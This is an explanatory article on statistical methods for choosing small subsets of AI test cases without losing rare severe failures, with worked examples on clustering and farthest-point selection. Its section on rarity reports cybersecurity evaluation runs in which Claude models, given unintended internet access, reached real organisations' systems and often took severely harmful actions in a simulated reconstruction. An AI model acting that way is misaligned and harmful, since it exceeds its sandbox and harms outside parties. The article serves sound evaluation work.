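# Selecting a fixed budget of AI test cases while keeping rare severe failures

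## What is being selected, and how can a small test set miss the worst failures?

Test case selection means running a system on part of a test collection and using the result in place of the full result. Software engineers have long relied on it because rerunning a large test suite after every change to a program takes too long. Evaluators of AI systems face the same problem, often at a higher price per test. An AI agent (a language model that works through a task in many steps, with tools such as a terminal or a browser) may call the underlying model many times on a single task. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of running GPT 5.2 Codex on all 500 programming tasks in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified at $225. A subset of 100 tasks cost $47, and the success rate on it differed from the full result by 0.8 percentage points.

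That saving applies to estimating an average. For safety, a few failures far worse than the rest may matter more than the average, and a subset can match the average closely while containing none of them.

### Pool, budget and severity

The *pool* is all the test cases the evaluator can choose from. A *test case* is one input and a criterion for judging what the system does with it. For example, it could be a broken program and the tests that a repair must pass, or a request for dangerous information and a rule for what counts as refusing. The *budget* is the number of runs the evaluator can make or answers they can have graded. Budgets of a few hundred are common. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a study of language models for code, uses 200 test inputs, following earlier work that treated budgets of about this size as a fair balance between labelling cost and statistical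 reliability.

A *failure* is a run that does not meet the criterion, and its *severity* is the harm it does on some stated scale. A *severe failure* does far more harm than an ordinary one. The *tail* is the small share of cases, or of one case's possible outputs, with the greatest harm. Most safety benchmarks have no severity scale. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 166 rely mainly or wholly on the share of cases passed or failed. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. Safety engineers usually treat risk as severity combined with likelihood, which a pass rate cannot measure.

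*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) gives an example of what a pass rate leaves out. It scored answers to a pool of 10,000 questions from 0 (correct) to 4 (a confident fabrication). Two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, had the same error rate of 58.6%. But according to Wang's fitted curves, in the upper part of the scale each extra point of severity cut the number of errors at or above that level by a factor of about 13 for Ministral-14B and only about 4.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The size of that gap deserves little trust, because the language models that graded the answers agreed only moderately, and the ranking of models by how quickly errors became rarer with severity mostly disappeared when Wang merged the nine severity levels into five. *SHARP* (2026), which deals with social harms, also finds that systems with similar averages can differ widely in their rare severe failures.

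### A pool of 10,000 cases

Suppose an evaluator has a pool of 10,000 cases and a budget of 200. If the evaluator ran them all, the system would pass 9,500, fail 490 mildly and fail 10 severely. The evaluator scores a mild failure, such as a rude reply, as harm 1 and a severe one, such as deleting a customer's records, as harm 100.

| Outcome | Cases | Harm per case | Total harm | Share of all harm |
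|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 9,500 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Mild failure | 490 | 1 | 490 | 33% |
| Severe failure | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 67% |
| Whole pool | 10,000 | 0.149 on average | 1,490 | 100% |

The failure rate is 5% and the mean harm (total harm divided by the number of cases) is 0.149. One case in a thousand causes two thirds of the harm. The ratio of 100 to 1 is the evaluator's own judgment, and at 10 to 1 the same ten cases would cause only 17% of the harm.

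The simplest way to spend the budget is a uniform random draw, which gives every case the same chance of selection. That chance is 200 in 10,000, or 2%, so each case has a 98% chance of staying out. For the subset to contain no severe case, all ten must stay out, and the probability of that is 0.98 multiplied by itself ten times, which is about 0.82. (The ten events are not quite independent, since a case that takes a place leaves fewer for the others, but the exact calculation also gives 0.82.)

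| Severe cases in the subset | Share of draws | Average failure rate in such draws | Average mean harm in such draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 4.9% | 0.049 |
| One | 16.7% | 5.4% | 0.55 |
| Two or more | 1.6% | 5.9% or more | 1.05 or more |

The failure rate barely changes from row to row. It varies more by chance from one draw to the next. About a quarter of draws have a failure rate below 3.5% or above 6.5%, so an evaluator who looked only at that rate could not tell which row applied.

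By contrast, almost no draw gives an estimate of mean harm close to the true value of 0.149. A subset with no severe cases would need about 30 mild failures to reach that value, three times the expected number. A subset with one severe case overestimates mean harm, because each of the 200 selected cases represents 50 in the pool, so the one severe case is counted as 50 when the pool has only ten.

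Statisticians call this procedure *unbiased* because its estimates, averaged over all possible draws, equal the true value. Here, the many low estimates and the few high ones average out to the true value of 0.149. But an evaluator makes only one draw. If many evaluators each drew their own 200 cases, about four in five would typically report a third of the true harm, and most of the others would report nearly four times the true amount.

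Drawing more cases at random raises the chance of including a severe one only slowly. The evaluator would have to run about 670 cases for an even chance of including at least one, and about 2,600, a quarter of the pool, for a 95% chance.

### Estimating, ranking and discovering

Which test cases to select from a pool depends on the evaluator's aim. *Estimation* means using the selected cases to infer a quantity, such as a failure rate or mean harm, for the whole pool or for deployment. *Ranking* means putting several systems in the right order. *Discovery* means finding as many severe failures as the budget allows, whatever their share of the pool.

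A task that nearly all systems pass, or nearly all fail, does little to help rank them. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, therefore kept only tasks with past pass rates between 30% and 70%. This removed 44–70% of the tasks and largely preserved the agents' ranking. When the software around the model changed, the agents' absolute scores were harder to predict than their ranking.

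To measure how much the aims differ in practice, Asgari and colleagues took published results for 12 to 101 agents on each of ten benchmarks and asked what an evaluator would have concluded from a subset of the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, estimates from a random subset of 100 of the 500 tasks differed from an agent's true success rate by a median of 3.3 percentage points. Category Partition, which groups tasks by visible features such as topic and length and takes one from each group in turn, reduced the error to 1.8 points. An adaptation of Ndzomga's rule, which picked the tasks with past pass rates closest to 50%, was off by 12.6 points. Ndzomga designed the rule for another purpose, so this error is not a defect in it.

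When a separate language model judged the difficulty of each task beforehand and the evaluator ran the hardest ones first, 53% of the selected tasks exposed a failure, compared with 27% in a random subset. One method of this kind misjudged the success rate by 25.8 points. Such an error is expected, because a subset in which about half the tasks fail cannot give a fair average for a benchmark in which about a quarter do. No method was best on every benchmark. On the competitive programming benchmark USACO, Category Partition was off by 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random selection.

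Every failed task counts the same in these results, so they are evidence about finding failures in general and only indirectly about finding severe ones. In the pool of 10,000, a method could fill all 200 places with mild failures, since there are 490 of them, and miss all ten severe ones. A subset that was perfect for discovery would include all ten severe cases, but its plain average would then put mean harm at 5 or more, over thirty times the true figure. An evaluator who wants to use one subset for both discovery and estimation has to correct for how the cases were chosen.

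### Two ways for a failure to be rare

So far we have assumed that each case in the pool has one fixed outcome. But real systems often give different outputs to the same input, so a severe failure can be rare for two reasons.

Sometimes only a few cases trigger a severe failure. In July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of cybersecurity evaluations in which its Claude models might have had internet access. The evaluations asked a model to break into a fictional target inside a supposedly sealed environment. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes six runs in which a misconfiguration had left internet access open and a model gained access to the systems of real organisations. Four of the six came from the same evaluation. A random sample of 200 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 99% chance of missing all six.

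In September Anthropic reported a seventh such run, from transcripts outside the first search. A wider automated scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar or worse severity. Yet the behaviour was common once a model was in the right situation. In a simulated reconstruction of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is cautious about how well simulated results apply to real systems.

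In other instances, many cases can trigger the failure, but each does so only rarely. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a given query produces the behaviour its *elicitation probability*, and observes that much of the risk often comes from the few queries where this probability is highest. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

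Some of that rise could come from errors by the automated judge that labelled the answers. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would mark about 63% of the requests. But another model, Olmo-3-7B, reached only 17.9% under the same judge, so false alarms probably explain a minor part of Llama's figure.

Severe failures are even harder to catch when few cases in the pool are severe and those cases fail in only some runs. Suppose each of the ten severe cases in the pool failed severely in only 30% of its runs. With one run per selected case, the chance of selecting a given severe case and seeing it fail would be 2% times 30%, or 0.6%, and about 94% of draws would show no severe failure. Repeated runs would make it easier to catch intermittent failures in the selected cases, but fewer cases could be selected, because 200 runs can cover 200 cases once or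 20 cases ten times.

### From the pool to deployment

Running all 10,000 cases would give the mean harm of the pool but not how much harm the system does in use, because the people who build test pools seldom try to copy everyday traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, note that developers generally choose test prompts because they are difficult, severe or adversarial. This makes sense for stress-testing, but the resulting rates are a poor guide to rates in deployment.

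Williams and colleagues checked this against real traffic. They had a new model write the next reply in conversations between users and an earlier model, then compared the misbehaviour they found with what happened after release. For kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, this simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI also had a set of prompts that had previously made a model misbehave, but it covered only disallowed content, such as sexual material. For those kinds of misbehaviour, predictions from the simulation were correct 92% of the time, while predictions from the collected prompts were correct 54% of the time, close to chance. Even with realistic traffic, a simulation of 1 million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million, and deployed language models process billions of queries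 a day, according to Jones and colleagues.

In the running example, if the requests behind the ten severe cases were a hundred times rarer among users than in the pool, mean harm in deployment would be about 0.05 instead of 0.149. At a million requests a day, the system would still produce about ten severe failures daily.

Such calculations use three kinds of weight. The first is the number of pool cases that a selected case stands for. After a random draw, this is the *sampling weight*, one divided by the *inclusion probability* (the chance that the procedure picks that case). After clustering, it is the *group-size weight*, the number of pool cases in the group that has the selected case as its *representative*. A *severity weight* is the amount of harm that the chosen scale assigns to a failure, here 1 or 100. An *exposure weight* is how common a kind of case is in deployment relative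 to its share of the pool, which is one hundredth for the severe cases in the last example. All three apply only to cases that the evaluator has selected and run, so a severe case outside the subset adds nothing to the estimate, whatever its weight.

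## How does weighted clustering choose cases, and when does it keep the tail?

Weighted clustering uses what the evaluator knows about the cases before running them, which a random draw ignores. The evaluator sorts the pool into groups of similar cases, runs one representative from each group and multiplies its result by the size of the group. This can work well for estimating an average, but it reliably keeps the tail only if the severe cases resemble one another, and differ from the rest, in some way the evaluator can measure beforehand.

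### From features to a weighted estimate

The evaluator starts by describing every case with a list of numbers, its *features*. These numbers place the case in a space where similar cases lie close together. The number of groups, $k$, equals the budget, here 200. The most common method, *k-means*, looks for the grouping that makes the following sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{g=1}^{k}\ \sum_{i\in G_g}\lVert x_i-\mu_g\rVert^2$$

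Here $x_i$ is the position of case $i$, $G_g$ is group $g$, and $\mu_g$ is the average position of the group's members, its *centroid*. The sum is the total squared distance between the cases and the centres of their groups. A centroid is rarely a real case, so the evaluator runs the case nearest to it. *K-medoids* makes that step unnecessary, because each centre must itself be a case from the pool, $r_g$. It minimises

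$$\sum_{g=1}^{k}\ \sum_{i\in G_g} d(x_i,x_{r_g})$$

where $d$ is any measure of how much two cases differ. Some versions square it.

After running the representatives, the evaluator estimates mean harm as

$$\hat H=\sum_{g=1}^{k}\frac{n_g}{N}\,h_{r_g}$$

where $n_g$ is the group-size weight, $N$ is the size of the pool and $h_{r_g}$ is the harm that the representative of group $g$ did. Subtracting the true mean harm $H$ gives the error:

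$$\hat H-H=\sum_{g=1}^{k}\frac{n_g}{N}\left(h_{r_g}-\bar h_g\right)$$

with $\bar h_g$ as the average harm in the group. The estimate is exact if every representative does its group's average harm, and errors in different groups may also cancel out. But harm appears in neither of the two sums that the methods minimise. Clustering makes groups compact in their features, and the evaluator has to hope that compact groups are also uniform in harm.

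Picking the case nearest to a centre involves no randomness, so the usual standard error for a random sample does not apply. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on shrinking benchmarks, notes that a score from such a fixed selection may describe a new, shorter test rather than the original pool.

### Choosing the features

The easiest features to obtain come from the text of the cases. An *embedding* model turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content lie close together. This requires no earlier test results, so it works for a new pool. But a system may behave differently on similar texts. Requests to delete a test database and to delete the live one may differ by a single word, and an embedding will probably place them close together.

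Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023), in *Anchor Points*, found a harmless example of the same mismatch. Among six subjects from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, high-school physics and college physics shared the most vocabulary, but questions from the two were often not close together when compared by how well models did on them. They therefore described each question by the probability that each of a set of earlier models gave to the correct answer. For each pair of questions, they calculated the correlation between these probabilities across models and used one minus that correlation as the dissimilarity. They then used k-medoids to group the questions and pick a representative of each group, called an anchor point, which they weighted by the group's share of the benchmark.

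Vivek and colleagues tested this on six language-classification tasks with 87 combinations of model and prompt. They used ten randomly chosen combinations to select between 1 and 30 anchors, then used the anchors to rank the other 77, and repeated this 100 times. In one task, which was to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, three anchors out of 872 sentences identified the better of two models 84% of the time, compared with 67% for three random sentences. Two of the anchors had weights of 0.47 and 0.48. The third, a difficult sentence, had a weight of 0.05 and so represented about 44 sentences. With so few anchors, a kind of case that made up one thousandth of the pool would have been unlikely to get one.

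Many benchmarks record only whether an answer was right. Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, adapted the method to them. With 300 earlier models, a question becomes a list of 300 ones and zeros, and k-means groups questions that the same models got right. They also tried a shorter description from *item response theory*, which designers of school and university tests use to separate the difficulty of a question from the ability of the person answering it. In their version, the probability that model $l$ answers question $i$ correctly is

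$$p_{il}=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\alpha_i^{\top}\theta_l+\beta_i)}$$

where $\theta_l$ lists the model's abilities, $\alpha_i$ says how much the question draws on each ability, and $\beta_i$ is its difficulty. Polo and colleagues fitted these numbers to the earlier results and clustered the questions by $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$, at most 16 numbers per question instead of hundreds.

For the main test they collected the results of 395 models from a public leaderboard, used three quarters of the models to choose the questions, and estimated the scores of the remaining quarter, which was either chosen at random or made up of the most recent models. On MMLU, 100 of about 14,000 questions gave an average error of about 2 percentage points. For 40 models specialised in fields such as code, biology or finance, the clusters based on right and wrong answers became clearly less accurate, while those based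 on item response theory became only slightly less accurate. How much clustering improves on random subsets varies with the setting, and *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) compares several such methods on 70 benchmarks.

Neither study had a severity scale, and a pass/fail record scores mild and severe failures alike as zero. The records also don't distinguish between cases that every earlier system passed. Suppose there are 6,000 such cases among the 10,000. Their lists of results are identical, so the distance between any two is zero, and k-means puts them all in one group with one representative, however many groups the evaluator asks for. If the ten severe cases are in that group, the chance that the representative is one of them is 10 in 6,000. If the representative fails mildly, that one result adds 60 percentage points to the estimated failure rate. Item response theory does not help,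 because cases with identical records get practically identical values of $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$.

Polo and colleagues expect larger errors for models that fail simple questions but answer complicated ones correctly, which they name as their main limitation. A new system that fails severely where all its predecessors passed is a version of this problem. Their best estimates combined the weighted score with predictions for the questions they had not run. Those predictions also rely on the earlier models, so a kind of failure that none of those models had would hardly change the result.

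Clustering is still common. Ling and colleagues compare ten representative methods for shrinking a single benchmark, and five of them use it. The features they cluster on range from the text of the cases to the results of earlier models. MiniLongBench combines both kinds of feature, which would at least split the 6,000 cases by subject. TailoredBench first runs a small set of questions on the new model to see which earlier models it resembles.

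### Why the centres follow the bulk

Clustering may not give the severe cases their own group, even when the features separate them from the rest. K-means and k-medoids each minimise a sum over all 10,000 cases, so a centre reduces that sum most where it shortens many distances at once.

Suppose a typical case lies one unit from its group's centre, and adding one more centre among the ordinary cases would reduce the total squared distance by 20. Ten severe cases lie close together, at a distance $D$ from the nearest centre. Without a centre of their own, they add $10D^2$ to the total, so they get one only if $10D^2$ is more than 20, which means $D$ must be above 1.4. A single severe case would have to be about 4.5 units away, so an isolated case must be much more unusual than a group of similar ones to get a centre. These figures are for k-medoids with squared distances. In k-means, the threshold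 for the ten cases is slightly higher because they pull the shared centre towards themselves.

The threshold also depends on how many ordinary cases the pool contains. If the evaluator added nine close variants of every ordinary case, one more centre among them would reduce the total squared distance by about 200 instead of 20, and the ten severe cases would have to be 4.5 units away instead of 1.4 to get their own centre. *Weighted Clustering* (Ackerman, Ben-David and colleagues, 2011) treats such duplicates as weights and proves that k-means and k-medoids respond to them on every dataset. However well separated a small group is, some weighting of the points makes these methods miss it. The paper says they tend to "zoom in" on dense areas and effectively ignore sparse ones. Some other methods ignore weights, including k-center, which minimises the largest distance instead of a total.

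The best grouping is also hard to find. The usual k-means algorithm starts with guessed centres, assigns each case to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its cases, and repeats the last two steps. If the starting centres are 200 random cases, there is an 82% chance that none of them is severe, and the later steps may never move a centre to the small group of severe cases, even where that would lower the total. Choosing starting centres that are far apart and restarting several times both reduce this risk.

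Vivek and colleagues saw a similar problem with film reviews. When they used 30 anchors to predict a model's answers to all the other sentences, they predicted poorly for a small set of sentences in a sparsely populated region. That region stayed poorly covered when they changed the random seed or the number of anchors. They think this suggests that small test sets may leave out minorities, such as speakers of less common languages. The result fits the arithmetic above, although the data had no measure of harm.

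Denser parts of the pool get more centres, but not in proportion to their density. Where cases are far apart, a group reaches a large total squared distance with few members, so groups in sparse areas tend to be smaller. Sparse areas therefore tend to supply more than their share of the selected cases. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2022) point out in *An optimal transport approach for selecting a representative subsample* that the distribution of cases chosen by methods such as k-medoids need not approach that of the full collection as the subset grows. An evaluator therefore needs the group-size weights to estimate even a simple failure rate.

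### The pool of 10,000 in 200 groups

In the best case for clustering, the features separate the three outcomes perfectly. The ten severe cases form one group, the 490 mild failures fill ten groups, and the passes fill the other 189.

| Outcome | Groups | Cases per group | Harm of the representative | Contribution to mean harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe failure | 1 | 10 | 100 | 0.100 |
| Mild failure | 10 | 49 | 1 | 0.049 |
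| Pass | 189 | about 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole pool | 200 | | | 0.149 |

The estimate is exact, and a single run covers the entire tail. Without the weights, a plain average of the 200 results would be 0.55, nearly four times the true mean harm, because it would treat the severe group as if it were as large as the others.

Now suppose that the features have nothing to do with severity. The pool divides into 200 groups of 50, and the ten severe cases fall in ten different groups. Each severe case has a 2% chance of being its group's representative, the same as its chance of being picked in a random draw, so clustering does nothing to keep the tail. The results are also much like those of a random draw. Usually the selection contains no severe case and the estimate is near 0.049. When it does contain one, there is usually only one, which counts as 50 and brings the estimate to about 0.55.

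Clustering may do worse than a random draw at selecting severe cases. It represents each group by the case nearest the centre, which is the most typical one. If severe cases tend to be odd, with unusual wording or a rare combination of tools, they lie towards the edges of their groups and have less than a 2% chance of being selected. Repeating the evaluation does not help if the evaluator clusters the pool once and runs the same 200 cases every month, because if the first run contains no severe case, neither will the other eleven. An evaluator who drew 200 new random cases every month would have only about a 9% chance of selecting no severe case in a year.

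### Drawing the selection towards severe cases

The evaluator can try to make the selection depend on severity. Nobody knows the outcomes before the runs, so the evaluator has to predict them, usually with a *surrogate*, a model or classifier that takes less compute to run and predicts where the tested system will fail. The calculations below assume at first that the predictions are right.

One option is to multiply each case's squared distance in the clustering by its predicted harm, with a minimum weight of 1 so that expected passes still count. In the version of the pool with scattered severe cases, a severe case one unit from its representative then adds 100 to the total instead of 1. That is five times the reduction from placing a centre among the ordinary cases, so each of the ten severe cases gets its own centre. Ackerman and colleagues prove more generally that, with large enough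 weights, k-means and k-medoids will put any chosen set of up to $k$ cases into separate groups. The proof applies to the best possible grouping, which the usual algorithms only approximate.

This is ideal for discovery, since the subset contains all ten severe cases. But it can badly distort the estimate of mean harm, because the ordinary cases around a severe one are now closer to it than to any other representative and so join its group. If each of the ten groups has 50 members, the weighted estimate counts 500 cases as severe and puts mean harm at about 5, over thirty times the true value. The evaluator can avoid this by letting each suspected severe case represent only itself and assigning its neighbours to the nearest ordinary representative.

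The estimate also goes wrong if the evaluator reuses the weights that placed the centres as group-size weights. Suppose each of the ten severe cases forms a group of one. Each has a group-size weight of 1, and together they contribute the correct 0.1 to estimated mean harm. But a program that clusters weighted data may report the total weight of each group instead of the number of cases in it. The severe cases then have a weight of 100 each, or 1,000 out of a total of 10,990, so they seem to make up 9% of the pool instead of 0.1%. Since each also did harm of 100, severity is counted twice, and estimated mean harm comes to about 9.1, some sixty times too high. The estimated failure rate is also wrong, at 13.6% instead of 5%. The evaluator should therefore discard the placement weights once the representatives are fixed and count the cases in each group.

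The evaluator can also include severity in the features. If records show how much harm earlier systems did on each case, on the same scale of 0, 1 and 100, a single severe failure moves a case about 100 units away from the others. Its squared distance of 10,000 is more than the combined contribution of all the mild failures of twenty such systems, so k-means will almost certainly give it a centre. This method needs no surrogate and doesn't change the group-size weights, but it works only for cases on which an earlier system has already failed severely.

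Clustering the suspected severe cases separately is simpler and gives the evaluator more control. Suppose the surrogate flags 60 cases, including eight of the ten severe ones. The evaluator runs all 60, each with a weight of 1, and divides the other 9,940 cases into 140 groups of 71. The eight severe cases contribute 0.08 to the estimate. With 97% probability, neither of the two missed severe cases is a representative, and the estimate is 0.129, not far below the true 0.149. In the remaining 3%, a missed severe case counts as 71 cases and adds 0.71. The estimate for mild failures also becomes somewhat rougher, because fewer and larger groups cover the ordinary cases.

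A less precise surrogate might flag 300 cases, which the evaluator could divide into 60 groups of five. Some severe cases would not be chosen as representatives, but each one chosen would add only 0.05 to mean harm, compared with 0.5 in groups of 50. Keeping groups small where severe failures are likely limits how much any one result can shift the average.

A third possibility is to keep the groups as they are and run the member of each that the surrogate predicts is worst, instead of the most typical one. With perfect predictions, the subset again includes all ten scattered severe cases. But about 92% of the groups of 50 also contain at least one mild failure, so nearly every representative fails. The estimated failure rate is about 92% and the estimated mean harm about 5.9, which is how much harm the system would do if every case were as bad as the worst in its group. This harm estimate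 is forty times too high, and it is guaranteed to be an upper limit on the true mean only if the predictions are perfect.

A group's worst member can still be useful if it counts only for itself. The evaluator could form 100 groups of 100 and run two cases from each, giving the predicted worst a weight of 1 and the most typical of the others a weight of 99. If the ten severe cases are in ten different groups and the surrogate picks them all, they contribute exactly 0.1 to the estimate, and the typical cases supply nearly all of the rest. This protection depends on the surrogate's accuracy. A severe case that it fails to flag has about a 1% chance of being run as the typical member of its group, compared with 2% in a random draw of 200.

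## How does dissimilarity-based selection choose cases, and does it reach severe failures?

Dissimilarity-based selection repeatedly adds the case least like those already selected, so it can pick a single odd case as easily as one from a group of a thousand. Clustering tends to overlook a few odd cases because they add little to a total over the whole pool. Dissimilarity-based selection is therefore good at reaching the edges of a pool, but it reaches severe failures only if they lie near those edges.

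### Adding the farthest case

The standard version is the *maximum dissimilarity algorithm*, or farthest-point selection. It uses the same features as clustering and has four steps:

1. Choose a starting case.
2. For every unselected case, find the distance to the nearest selected case.
3. Select the case for which that distance is largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget is full.

If $S$ is the set of cases selected so far, the next one is

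$$i^*=\arg\max_{i\notin S}\ \min_{j\in S}\ d(x_i,x_j)$$

*Analysis of clustering and selection algorithms* (Camus, Mendez and colleagues, 2011) credits Kennard and Stone with first describing the method in 1969. The version by Camus and colleagues starts from the case with the largest total distance to all the others. It stores each case's distance to its nearest selected case, so after each step the program only compares the pool with the newest selection. To pick 200 cases from 10,000, this takes about 2 million distance calculations instead of nearly 200 million.

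The algorithm gives an approximate solution to the *k-center* problem, which is to choose $k$ cases so that no case in the pool is far from a selected one:

$$\min_{|S|=k}\ \max_{i}\ \min_{j\in S}\ d(x_i,x_j)$$

The largest remaining distance is the *covering radius*. Finding the smallest possible covering radius is impractical for a large pool, but *Clustering to Minimize the Maximum Intercluster Distance* (Gonzalez, 1985) proves that farthest-point selection gives a radius at most twice as large, whichever case it starts from. The proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning a detour through a third case is never shorter than the direct route.

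Let $r$ be the smallest possible radius with $k$ groups. After $k$ selections, every case lies within $2r$ of a selected one. To prove this, suppose some case lay more than $2r$ from every selected one. The algorithm took the farthest case at each step, so each selected case was also more than $2r$ from those before it. That makes $k+1$ cases, all more than $2r$ apart. But the best solution has only $k$ groups, so two of them share a group. Both are within $r$ of the group's centre, so they are at most $2r$ apart, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for any smaller number of selections, so an evaluator who runs the cases in order and stops early keeps the guarantee for the cases already run.

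A tail case that lies farther than the covering radius from every other case must be in the subset, since nothing else would cover it. If a small group lies that far from the rest of the pool, at least one of its members must be in the subset. Unlike in clustering, adding many close variants of ordinary cases would barely change the selection.

### Two selections from 102 cases

A small pool makes the difference from clustering easy to check. It has ten cases at each whole-number harm score from 0 to 9, one case at 15 and one at 20. The true mean is 4.75. The evaluator can run only two cases, and the distance between two cases is simply the difference in their harm scores. (In practice nobody knows those scores beforehand.)

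| Method | Selected | Group sizes | Estimated mean | Highest harm seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 2 and 7 | 50 and 52 | 4.55 | 7 |
| Farthest-point, starting at 5 | 5 and 20 | 100 and 2 | 5.29 | 20 |
| Farthest-point, starting at the most isolated case | 20 and 0 | 2 and 100 | 0.39 | 20 |

Clustering puts the scores from 0 to 4 in one group and the rest in the other. Its estimate of the mean is 0.2 too low, but an evaluator who saw the two results would see no harm above 7. Farthest-point selection starting at 5 picks 20 next, which is the true maximum, and overestimates the mean by 0.54. Most of that error comes from the starting case, because a case with harm 5 represents 100 cases whose average harm is 4.5.

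The starting rule that Camus and colleagues used would pick 20 first and then 0. The subset again includes the true maximum, but a harmless case represents all 100 cases from 0 to 9, and the estimated mean falls to 0.39. The group-size weights are correct in all three rows, but they cannot fix an estimate when a group's representative is its most extreme member.

A third run helps clustering more than it helps farthest-point selection. K-means then puts the cases at 15 and 20 in their own group, runs one of them, and estimates the mean at 4.71 or 4.80. Farthest-point selection that started with 5 and 20 has a tie between 0 and 15 for its third case. Taking 15 improves the estimate slightly to 5.25, but taking 0 lowers it to 3.82, which is worse than with two runs. So clustering missed the tail here only because the budget was so small, while the estimate from farthest-point selection can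 get worse as the budget grows.

### Evidence from wave records

Coastal engineers have a similar budget problem. They often have decades of deep-water wave data, but they cannot run a detailed simulation of the waves near the shore for every hour. Camus and colleagues compared three ways of choosing a small set of sea states to simulate. Their data came from a wave model and covered every hour from 1958 to 2001 at a site off north-west Spain, almost 400,000 sea states. They described each sea state by its wave height, the time between waves, and direction.

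The three methods were k-means, maximum dissimilarity and the *self-organizing map*, a form of clustering that links the centres in a grid, so that moving one centre also moves its neighbours. Camus and colleagues used each method to select sets of 25 to 1,600 representatives. At each size, they ran the two clustering methods from ten random starts and ran maximum dissimilarity, which involves no randomness, once.

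K-means represented average conditions best. For every number of representatives tested, it had the smallest average distance between a sea state and its representative, although maximum dissimilarity came close above about 200. Maximum dissimilarity was more accurate for high waves. Camus and colleagues used the representatives, weighted by group size, to estimate the 90th and 99th percentiles of wave height, the levels that only 10% and 1% of hours exceed. Maximum dissimilarity had almost no error at any size, even with 25 representatives, while the clustering methods needed more than 200 to be as accurate.

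They also estimated the average direction of the wave energy. This average weights each sea state by the square of its wave height, so it resembles a mean that gives severe cases extra weight. With fewer than 100 representatives, k-means was the most accurate method, ahead of maximum dissimilarity, with an error of at most one degree. A subset that includes the high waves can still give a poor severity-weighted average if the other representatives are not typical of their groups, as in the pool of 102 cases.

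These results are encouraging for an evaluator who cares about the tail, but wave height was both the measure of severity and one of the three features. The algorithm could reach the highest waves because it had the height of every wave beforehand. To do the same, an evaluator of an AI system would have to know how much harm each case causes before running it. The tail was also less rare. About 4,000 sea states, or 1%, lie above the 99th percentile, whereas severe failures make up 0.1% of the pool of 10,000 cases. On the other hand, Camus and colleagues helped the two clustering methods by first thinning the data for them to about 10,000 sea states, so that common conditions would not dominate.

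Barbariol, Falcieri and colleagues (2016), in *Wave extreme characterization using self-organizing maps*, later studied the weakness of these maps in more detail. They used 30 years of measurements from a tower off Venice, covering 50,503 sea states, and a map with 169 centres. The map described calm and moderate seas well but the most severe ones poorly. They attribute this partly to the rarity of severe states, which means the centres seldom adjust to them. Severe states are also far from the other data, so they benefit little when adjusting one centre also moves its neighbours.

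Barbariol and colleagues tried two main remedies. In the first, they thinned the data by maximum dissimilarity before making the map, which gives rare states more influence. In the second, they made another map from only the states above a threshold, such as the highest 3% of waves, and that map represented the extremes better. When a measure of severity is available for every case, then, selecting on it directly may work better than relying on diverse cases to include the severe ones.

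### Unusual cases and harmful cases

AI test cases usually have no such measure, and the distances come from the wording of a prompt or the structure of a task. Farthest-point selection then finds cases with unusual wording or structure, whether or not they are harmful. If an ordinary-looking prompt triggers a severe failure, this method may be less likely than a random draw to select that prompt.

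Suppose 9,000 of the pool's 10,000 cases look ordinary and lie close together, while the other 1,000 are unusual and spread out. Farthest-point selection might spend 40 of its 200 runs on the ordinary cases and 160 on the unusual ones. If severity is unrelated to a case's position within each group, the chances are as follows.

| Where the ten severe cases are | Chance of selecting each one | Chance of selecting at least one |
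|---|---|---|
| Among the unusual cases | 16% | 83% |
| Anywhere, with a random draw | 2% | 18% |
| Among the ordinary-looking cases | 0.4% | 4% |

The method makes finding a severe case more than four times as likely in the first situation, but only about a quarter as likely in the last. The evaluator may be unable to tell which situation applies before running any cases. The estimate of mean harm is also unreliable. Each selected ordinary case represents 225 others on average, so one severe case among them would add 2.25 to the estimate, which is fifteen times the true mean harm of the whole pool.

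Some severe failures probably occur in ordinary-looking cases. If the subset already contains the request to delete a test database, farthest-point selection treats the almost identical request to delete the live one as nearly redundant. The text of a task also may not show a fault such as the open internet connection in the Anthropic incidents.

Malformed cases cause the opposite problem. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 cases are cut off halfway, full of stray code or pasted in from another file. If each of these is farther from every other case than any two ordinary cases are from each other, farthest-point selection that starts from an ordinary case will fill all 199 remaining places with malformed ones. A random draw of 200 would include about six. The evaluator should clean the pool first, but carefully, because a filter that removes strange text may also remove attacks that depend on it.

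### Extreme representatives and even coverage

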